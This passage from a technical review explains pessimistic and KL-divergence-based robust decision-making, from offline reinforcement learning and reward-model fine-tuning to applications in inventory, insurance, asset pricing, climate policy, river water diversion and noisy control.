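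Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) call this approach double pessimism in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm considers every model that fits the data reasonably well, along with every model that a change in the environment might produce from each of these, and judges each policy by its worst result. The approach is meant for cases like a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to work in a real building, where even unlimited simulator data would not remove the difference between the two. They extend the guarantees from small tables of states to large problems, including some with neural network models, and prove that the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The dataset must cover what the best robust policy would encounter in the changed environments as well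 as in the original one. This condition is stronger than ordinary single-policy coverage, and it is hard to check because nobody has data from the changed environments.

### Pessimism about models and pessimism about values

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) distinguish two pessimistic rules that look alike in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. Under the robust rule, the algorithm finds the worst plausible model for each policy and picks the policy with the best worst case. Under the other rule, which some value-based methods follow, the algorithm takes these steps in the wrong order. It first finds the plausible model whose best achievable value is lowest, then follows the best policy for that model.

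Their example has two actions and two plausible models.

| | Reward if model 1 is true | Reward if model 2 is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action x | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Action y | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

The robust rule picks x. The other rule selects model 2, where the best achievable reward is 0.51 instead of 1, and then picks y because y is best in that model. If model 1 is true, this loses 1. Choosing x never loses more than 0.02. So an algorithm can use the lowest estimate of what is achievable and still take a large, avoidable risk.

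Value-based methods tend to follow the second rule because they learn only the value of behaving optimally from each state onwards, which isn't enough to work out how a fixed policy would do if a different model were true. Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that recovers most of the robust behaviour from the same information. It looks for a mixture of policies with low regret in every plausible model, but gives less weight to models that conflict with the other value functions still consistent with the data.

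They also prove that accurate values are not enough. In their construction, a learner chooses between two opening actions. The first has an average reward of ½ + Δ and leads to a state where a familiar action earns 1. The second has an average reward of ½ and leads to a state where the familiar action earns nothing. That state also has two untried actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −2, and the learner can't tell from the data which is which. The optimal values of the opening actions differ by only Δ, since a learner who knew the rewards could earn 1 in either state. But a cautious learner avoids the untried actions, so it earns about 1 less if it chooses the second opening.

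Telling the openings apart by their rewards takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or 10,000 when Δ is 0.01. The learner could instead trace where each opening leads, but the construction obscures this with many intermediate states. Confusing two actions whose values differ by 0.01 loses only 0.01 in simpler problems, but a hundred times as much here, because the values are that close only if the learner acts optimally afterwards.

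The choice of objective also matters. Maximising the worst-case reward and minimising the worst-case regret are different aims, as Jiang and Xie note, although they coincide when the model is known. For the two treatments, the reverse balls allow cure rates from 0.22 to 1 for the new treatment and from 0.69 to 0.88 for the standard one. Always using the standard treatment gives the highest worst-case cure rate, but its regret could reach 0.31. Giving the new treatment to 32% of patients reduces the worst-case regret to 0.21. The data don't determine which aim to choose. A third option is to maximise the worst-case improvement over current practice, so that the new policy does at least as well as the old one whenever the set contains the true model. A hospital might find this aim easier to defend than the other two.

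### When pessimism loses

The guarantees concern a policy that stops learning once it is in use. If the hospital could keep learning, the new treatment would look more attractive. Assuming all cure rates were equally likely before the data, the expected cure rates are now 0.75 for the new treatment and 0.79 for the standard one. Even a Bayesian with no pessimism would therefore give the next patient the standard treatment if that were the only decision to make. But the new treatment has a 49% chance of a true cure rate above 0.8. The pessimistic algorithm never learns that rate, whereas someone who learned it before treating a long series of patients could expect to cure 85% of them instead of 79%.

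Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, demonstrate this with a choice between two options, called arms. One arm gives a reward half the time, and the dataset contains no trials of the other. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, an agent always picks the familiar arm. An agent that maximises its average return over all plausible models tries the unknown arm for a while, then settles on whichever is better. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unknown arm is worse, but much better when the unknown arm is better.

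An algorithm called NEUBAY implements this approach by training a hundred models of the environment and a policy that remembers what has happened so far. In simulated control tasks, removing the penalty makes the algorithm overestimate the value of actions that the data don't cover, and then build further estimates on these errors. NEUBAY addresses this by simulating much further ahead. An H-step estimate is the total of H simulated rewards plus δ^H times the estimated value of the final state. With δ = 0.99, five steps leave 95% of any error in that final value, while 256 steps leave 8%.

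Small model errors accumulate over long simulations, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Its simulations still often run for hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened them by lowering the stopping threshold, the average score on one benchmark, D4RL locomotion, fell from 80 to 23. NEUBAY therefore uses uncertainty to decide when to end a simulation rather than to reduce rewards.

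On average, the best pessimistic methods still did better. NEUBAY scored 80.1 on D4RL locomotion against 83.6 for the best competitor, and 64.7 against 73.3 on a similar benchmark with less varied data. On a set of maze tasks it scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best competitor that also learns a model. The results varied with the type of data:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
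|---|---|---|
| Low-quality behaviour | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This pattern fits the theory fairly well. Staying close to poor recorded behaviour has little benefit. When the recorded behaviour was reasonably good but narrow, the data cover a good policy and little else, which is the case where the guarantee for pessimism holds.

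Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY itself, which is a cleaner comparison. On D4RL locomotion, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score, but the largest one lowered it from 80 to 57. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, however, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. This suggests that the strength of pessimism should be tuned for each dataset. But Ni and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, chose settings by testing the policies in the true environment, which a hospital with only its old records can't do.

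### A KL penalty on the agent's own policy

KL divergence has another common use in reinforcement learning, where it looks like the penalty objective but has a different purpose. Developers often fine-tune a language model to score highly on a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would rate an answer. To keep the language model from drifting too far, they maximise

E_π[r] − λ × KL(π||π0),

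where π is the distribution of answers from the model in training, π0 is the distribution from the original model and r is the predicted rating.

In the robust problem, an imagined opponent picks the distribution in order to make things worse. Here the agent picks it in order to make things better. The algebra is the same, so the solution is again an exponential tilt, with π proportional to π0 × exp(r/λ), and the value of the objective is

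λ log E_π0[exp(r/λ)].

This is the entropic formula with rewards in place of losses, which makes it optimistic. Suppose the original model gives an answer worth 10 with probability 0.1, and otherwise an answer worth 0. With λ = 10, training raises the probability of the good answer to 0.232, and the objective is 1.59, compared with the original model's average reward of 1. The insurance example used the same numbers, but there the tilt made a loss more likely. A pessimist who feared that the probabilities were wrong would use −λ log E_π0[exp(−r/λ)], which is 0.65.

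The penalty discourages unusual answers, which may be the ones that the reward model scores least accurately. But it does so only weakly, because it grows with the logarithm of π/π0. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 14λ while scoring all other answers at zero. The trained model then gives that answer more than half the time.

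Jiang and Xie raise a related objection for long sequences. Limiting how much more likely each action becomes doesn't keep the whole sequence close to the data. If each of twenty steps is 1.5 times as likely as before, the sequence is over 3,000 times as likely. They report that research on language models has also found that KL terms alone are not enough to stop a policy from moving outside the data.

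The penalty also does not depend on the amount of evidence. In the example of the two treatments, setting π0 to the doctors' past choices gives the new treatment a probability of 2/102. With λ = 0.1 and the observed cure rates as rewards, the resulting policy uses the new treatment for 13% of patients. If there were a hundred times as many records with the same proportions, the new treatment would have cured 200 patients out of 200, and the policy would still use it for 13% of patients. But the new treatment's lower confidence bound would rise from 0.22 to 0.985, and a pessimistic algorithm would switch to it.

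### Robustness to the reward

There is nevertheless a sense in which the KL penalty on a policy is robust. Let an opponent subtract an amount Δ from the reward of each answer, where Δ can be negative. The identity behind the KL formula also works in reverse, and gives

E_π[r] − λ × KL(π||π0) = minimum of E_π[r − Δ] over all Δ with E_π0[exp(Δ/λ)] ≤ 1.

So an agent with a KL penalty acts as if it were maximising its worst-case reward over a set of changes to the reward. The opponent's best choice is to subtract Δ = λ log(π/π0) from each answer's reward, which lowers it for answers the agent has made more likely and raises it for the others. In the example, the good answer loses 8.41 and the rest gain 1.59. Every answer is then worth 1.59, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy.

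*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes this game and shows that the opponent leaves the agent indifferent. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that agents with a bonus for acting randomly are robust to certain changes in both the reward and the environment's dynamics. This bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform π0. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans et al., 2022) works out the set of reward changes for KL and for a wider family of divergences.

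These results are consistent with the optimistic formula because the agent's optimism and pessimism are relative to different baselines. The agent expects its new policy to earn more than the original policy's average reward, but less than it would expect if it trusted r completely.

The constraint on Δ limits the reward errors that the robustness covers. For an answer with probability p under the original model, the opponent can subtract at most λ log(1/p). That is 13.8λ for the one-in-a-million answer, which is why an error of 14λ was enough to defeat the penalty. For an answer that the original model gives half the time, the limit is 0.7λ. The protection therefore suits errors that are larger for rarer answers, which is somewhat reasonable because a reward model has usually been trained on fewer examples of them. But the reward model could also be wrong about common answers or right about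 rare ones. A developer who can measure the reward model's uncertainty directly can subtract a lower-confidence penalty from r as well.

A KL penalty can also make offline learning easier. The difficult construction of Liu and colleagues relied on a tiny difference in value that changed which action was best. With a KL penalty, a small change in value changes the policy only slightly. They show that the data needed for a loss of ε grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in an earlier analysis. Their loss includes the KL penalty, however, so the result concerns the best penalised policy, not the one with the highest reward. The bound on the loss also grows as 1/λ² when λ is small, and it gives no guarantee without a penalty.

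## Applications in economics, operations, insurance and engineering

Most of the numbers so far come from small examples and general theorems. Applied studies show the gains and losses from KL robustness more clearly, though few of them test it on real outcomes.

| Decision | Role of KL | Parameter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock orders and warehouse sites | ball around past demand | 5–25% of the largest useful radius | new simulated demand |
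| Insurance premiums | entropic risk measure | λ from 0.34 to 0.5 | new simulated losses |
| Holding risky assets | penalty on a model of growth | set by detection-error probability | fit to past prices |
| Cutting emissions | penalty on climate models and their weights | the planner's judgement | models only |
| Diverting river water | penalty on a fitted flow distribution | varied over a range | simulation from the fitted model |
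| Controlling a plant with noisy measurements | ball containing all permitted noise | radius of 1.817, derived | simulation with permitted noise |

### Stock orders and warehouse sites

In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders stock before it knows demand. Kocuk uses a version where each unit costs 1 to order, each unit of unmet demand costs 2 and each leftover unit costs 1. The nominal model is the frequencies in 100 simulated demands. He sets the radius as a percentage of the largest useful one, then measures costs on 100 new demands from the same distribution.

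| Demand | Radius, % of limit | Order | Average cost | Standard deviation | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0 | 4 | 7.59 | 3.04 | 13.60 |
| Poisson | 5–15 | 5 | 7.73 | 2.40 | 12.60 |
| Poisson | 20–25 | 6 | 8.44 | 1.86 | 12.00 |
| Uniform | 0–5 | 4 | 8.08 | 2.92 | 13.80 |
| Uniform | 10–20 | 5 | 8.67 | 2.22 | 12.80 |
| Uniform | 25 | 6 | 9.53 | 1.94 | 12.00 |
| Binomial | 0 | 4 | 6.76 | 2.38 | 11.40 |
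| Binomial | 5–25 | 5 | 7.02 | 1.67 | 10.40 |

Running out costs more than having stock left over, so the worst-case model has higher demand and the robust shop orders more. With Poisson demand, the first extra unit was worth ordering because it added only 0.14 to the average cost and took 1.00 off the average of the worst tenth. The second added 0.71 and took off only 0.60. At radii above 25% of the limit, the Poisson orders became so large that Kocuk judged them overly conservative, and the results were worse. Because orders are whole numbers, many changes of radius leave the order unchanged.

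The new demands came from the same source as the old ones, so the test doesn't measure protection against a changed market. The radii are also larger than sampling error requires. If the rarest demand appeared once in the hundred records, 5% of the limit is 0.23, while the 95% coverage radius for about a dozen possible demands is roughly 0.1. The results best fit a shop that is pessimistic by preference and will pay a little more on average for steadier costs.

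In Kocuk's second problem, the robust solution barely raises the average cost. Twelve customers live in two clusters, and the firm can open one warehouse midway between the clusters for 5, or one in each cluster for 10 apiece. If d is the average demand per customer, the expected cost is 5 + 4d with the central warehouse and 20 + d with the other two. The central warehouse was the solution under ordinary optimisation, and the pair was the robust solution at every radius he tried. With Poisson demand, switching to the pair raised the average cost from 24.96 to 24.99 and lowered the cost in the worst tenth of cases from 29.89 to 26.34.

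The two plans cost the same when demand d is 5, the mean of the Poisson distribution. In the uniform case, simulated demand averaged only about 4.5, and the robust plan cost 6% more.

### Insurance premiums from a sample

An insurer with a fixed λ should charge at least the entropic risk of the loss it takes on. In practice it has to estimate that risk from past losses, and the estimate tends to be too low. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, trace this bias to Jensen's inequality, which also biases the batch gradients in machine learning.

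In one example, losses follow a gamma distribution with mean 2.4 (shape 10, scale 0.24), and the correct premium at λ = 0.5 is 3.27. Half of the average of exp(L/λ) comes from losses above about 4.5, which happen only 1.1% of the time, so a sample of fifty has a 57% chance of containing none of them. The shortfall in the estimated premium grows with the insurer's caution, and for the most cautious insurers it was still significant with 500 records.

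Correcting the average error isn't enough. In another example with 10,000 records, an estimate based on leaving out one record at a time was too high on average but too low in more than three-quarters of samples, because a few samples gave enormous values. Sadana and colleagues therefore correct the median error, in three steps:

1. Fit a distribution to the recorded losses and compute its exact entropic risk.
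2. Draw many samples from the fitted distribution, each as large as the original dataset, and compute the entropic risk of each sample.
3. Take the median gap between the exact figure and the sample figures, and add it to the original estimate.

The correction depends on fitting a distribution with a realistic tail. Resampling the data fails because the data lack the rare losses, and an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit also leaves the estimate too low. Sadana and colleagues propose two better fits, both using mixtures of normal distributions. One splits the data into groups, computes the entropic risk in each, and adjusts the mixture until groups simulated from it have the same spread of risks. The other fits the mixture to the largest loss in each group, which is much faster but tends to overestimate the risk.

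Sadana and colleagues then simulate an insurer that offers cover to five households with correlated losses. The insurer chooses what share of each household's loss to cover and at what premium. A household accepts if the contract doesn't raise its estimated entropic risk. To allow for sampling error, the insurer also lets every recorded loss move by up to a distance ε, which defines a type of Wasserstein ball. They reject both kinds of KL ball for this purpose because KL balls have problems with unseen and unbounded losses, so KL enters only through the entropic objective.

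Ordinary cross-validation gave too small an ε because it used the same underestimates of risk. With the correction, the insurer's risk on a million new draws was close to what it could have achieved by choosing ε on those draws, but it also charged more per unit of expected cover. As the households' losses became more correlated, premiums rose further and the insurer offered much less cover, so households bear part of the burden of its caution.

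Premiums also rose with the number of records, which Sadana and colleagues attribute to more accurate estimates. But this can't be the whole explanation. The gamma scale in these simulations is 0.45, so the entropic risk of such a loss is finite only if 1/λ is below 1/0.45, or 2.22. Four of the five households have a 1/λ of 2.3 or more. Their true entropic risk is infinite, so their estimates would keep rising as larger samples included larger losses. With the largest samples, nearly every household paid at least twice its expected cover.

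The insurer's λ represents a preference, whereas the correction addresses the statistical risk of disappointment. The correction protects only weakly against that risk, because an estimate with the right median is still too low half the time.

### Asset prices and the cost of recessions

Risky assets have paid investors well over the long run. The economist Thomas Tallarini could reproduce this in a standard model of consumption only by assuming very high risk aversion. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent reinterpret his risk-aversion parameter as doubt about the model of consumption growth.

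In such a model, the extra return per unit of standard deviation is about γσ, where γ is relative risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. Market data suggest that this ratio is about 0.25 a quarter, and σ has been around 0.5% in the United States since the war, so γ must be about 50. Someone that risk-averse would give up 8.7% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%.

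Now suppose the consumer has logarithmic utility, which implies a γ of only 1, and a KL penalty of λ on alternative models. A permanent shock of one standard deviation changes lifetime utility by σ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Tilting a normal distribution therefore lowers the mean of the shock by

σ/((1 − δ)λ) standard deviations,

and the consumer demands the same return as someone with

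γ = 1 + 1/((1 − δ)λ).

With δ = 0.995, a λ of 4.1 gives a risk aversion γ of 50. Under the worst model, consumption grows about half a percentage point a year more slowly than under the nominal one. Fearing that slower growth is much less peculiar than having a risk aversion of 50. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* summarises the result as showing that modest model uncertainty can substitute for a large amount of risk aversion.

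Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, calibrate λ by detection-error probabilities and find that plausible values bring the price of uncertainty close to what asset returns require. How close depends on the detection-error threshold. In the earlier calculation for 200 quarters of data, a threshold of 20% accounted for about half of the observed 0.25, a threshold of 10% for 0.18, and a threshold of 5% for 0.23.

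Holding the detection-error probability fixed gives almost identical asset prices in the two models of consumption growth that Tallarini used. This is the calibration's one clear success, and it supports the earlier advice to recalibrate λ for each environment.

The choice of interpretation matters for economic policy. Robert Lucas asked how much consumption people would give up to eliminate economic fluctuations. With γ = 50 and the figures above, the answer is about 12% of consumption for ever, which would make stabilising the economy very valuable. If the premium reflects doubt, ordinary fluctuations account for only about 0.25% of consumption. The consumer would give up the rest to be sure of the growth model, and no stabilisation policy can provide that certainty.

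All this is a fit to past data, and the consumer with γ = 50 fits those data equally well. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* explains more generally that, in asset pricing, likelihood ratios can represent prices of risk, mistaken beliefs and other things.

Later versions make more distinctive predictions. Hansen and Sargent (2010) add uncertainty about which growth model is right, and find that the premium for uncertainty rises in bad times. In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2020), investors fear that low growth will last and that high growth won't, which also makes the premium vary over time. A fixed distaste for risk would not by itself produce this pattern. But the argument for pessimism still describes preferences, and doesn't show that investors with these fears did better than others.

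### Climate policy

Climate economists can't observe many independent climates, so a radius that depends on the number of records has little meaning for them. Hansen and Sargent quote researchers who argue that economic evaluations should include risks even when they are too poorly understood to quantify. They interpret this "deep uncertainty" as a lack of confidence in the probabilities themselves, and they can express it through their separate penalties on models and weights. Barnett, Brock, Hansen and Zhang (2024) take up the climate problem in a working paper, *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*.

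Uncertainty affects the timing of a policy as well as its strength. Hansen and Sargent dispute the common view that an uncertain policymaker should do little, but they also warn that considering only bad outcomes produces extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

In an invented example, a planner gives three models equal weight, with a KL penalty on changes to the weights. Under these models, unchecked emissions would cause damage of 2%, 5% and 14% of output. The planner can cut emissions now at a cost of 8%, or wait until the right model is known and cut them only if damage would be severe, at a total cost of 12% in that case.

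| Plan | Expected loss | Penalty with λ = 10 | Penalty with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions now | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Wait, then cut if necessary | 6.33 | 7.24 | 8.12 |
| Never cut emissions | 7.00 | 8.37 | 9.65 |

A moderately cautious planner rejects never acting but still prefers to wait. A more cautious planner acts at once, which would cost an extra 1.67% of output on average if the equal weights were right. Acting now amounts to treating the severe model as 72% likely. The planner can debate that figure with climate scientists, as Sims recommended for any worst-case prior, whereas few people have a view on whether λ should be 5 or 10.

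The example assumes that waiting will reveal the right model. If it might not, waiting is worth less. No historical record can settle how much less, so the case for pessimism rests on the planner's preferences, informed by the models.

### Diverting river water

*Distributionally robust decision-making under ambiguity* (Yoshioka, Tsujimura and colleagues, 2026) studies water diversion at two sites on the Hii River in Japan. At each site, managers choose what share of the water to divert at each level of flow. The nominal model is a flow distribution fitted to local measurements, and a KL penalty allows for errors in it.

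The first site is the intake of an idle hydropower plant. The plant should take as much water as possible without harming the ayu, a fish that does badly when the river is very low. The recorded flows have two peaks but the fitted distribution has only one, which is a reason to doubt the nominal model. Yoshioka and colleagues suspect that a smaller dam upstream causes the second peak.

At this site, strong aversion to ambiguity had the perverse result of making it optimal to take water even when the river was almost dry. This is partly because the objective penalises missing a target share of the water, whatever the flow. The penalty for leaving water in the river is therefore just as large when there is hardly any, although leaving it there then does little for the fish. The measure of danger also contributes, because it is the average of the lowest 20% of remaining flows. When the worst-case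 model puts more probability near zero, the cut-off for that 20% falls, so a flow that used to count as dangerously low may no longer do so.

Measuring diverted volume instead of diverted share would deal with the first problem, but Yoshioka and colleagues note that this change doesn't fit their theory. Making a decision robust to errors in the probabilities doesn't correct a flawed loss function, a complaint Sims made about monetary policy.

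The second site is a channel that diverts floods into the neighbouring Kando River. The optimal policy diverts nothing until the flow passes a threshold. A smaller λ gives the worst-case model a fatter upper tail, with little change to ordinary flows. But if λ is too small compared with the weight on floods, the average of the exponential loss may be infinite, the same problem that limited how cautious a risk-sensitive controller could be.

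Yoshioka and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of flows to see how large a channel the policy would need. The yearly maximum diversion averaged 383 cubic metres a second at a low weight on flood risk, 598 at eight times that weight, and 652 at sixteen times. These figures help size the channel, but they don't measure the value of KL robustness, because the researchers kept λ fixed and didn't compare the policy with a non-robust one. They also simulated the floods from the nominal model, whose possible errors the method is meant to guard against. Diverting more water carries more sediment into the Kando River, and the simulations didn't quantify that drawback.

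Pessimism at both sites is therefore justified by a preference. A better test would be to fit the model to the early years of the record and compare robust and ordinary policies on the later years.

### Control with hidden noise

A decision maker who knows which alternatives are possible can set the radius from that knowledge instead of from data or taste. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems*, Jang, Teranishi and Kim (2026) consider a plant that uses a paid remote server to compute its control signals. The plant adds random noise to every measurement it sends, to keep the server from learning its exact state. The server has only two pieces of information about the noise: that it is either normal or Laplace (a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails), and the permitted range for the size of each.

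The set of permitted distributions isn't convex, because a mixture of normal and Laplace noise is generally neither. Jang and colleagues therefore enclose the set in a KL ball. Their nominal model is the permitted normal noise with the smallest variance, and the radius is the largest divergence of any permitted distribution from it. In their example, 21 measurements and a permitted normal variance of 1.19 to 1.43 give a radius of 1.817. The control problem then has a known risk-sensitive solution for each λ, and a search finds the best λ, 28.1.

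Here the ball contains every permitted distribution, so the pessimistic estimate, which is the worst expected cost over the ball, is guaranteed to be at least the true expected cost, with no sampling error to consider. However, the ball is much larger than the set of permitted distributions. Most of its radius of 1.817 is needed only because the noise might be Laplace, and 0.19 would be enough if that were ruled out. The ball also contains normal noise with a variance 71% above the lower limit, although the permitted maximum is only 20% above it.

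Jang and colleagues compared the robust controller with an ordinary one at twelve permitted noise levels for each distribution, running 10,000 simulations at each level. The robust controller had lower costs at the 95th percentile and in the worst run, but slightly higher costs on average. This is odd because the original aim was to minimise the worst expected cost, which is an average. The exponential objective protected against bad runs, which was not part of that aim.

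A simpler method would probably have served the original aim better. With a linear controller, the expected cost under independent, zero-mean noise depends only on the noise variance and rises with it. The largest permitted variance is about 1.50, from Laplace noise at its upper limit. The best linear controller for the worst permitted case is therefore the ordinary one designed for that variance, which requires no KL ball. The ordinary controller in the comparison was designed for a variance of 1.19, the lowest permitted for normal noise.
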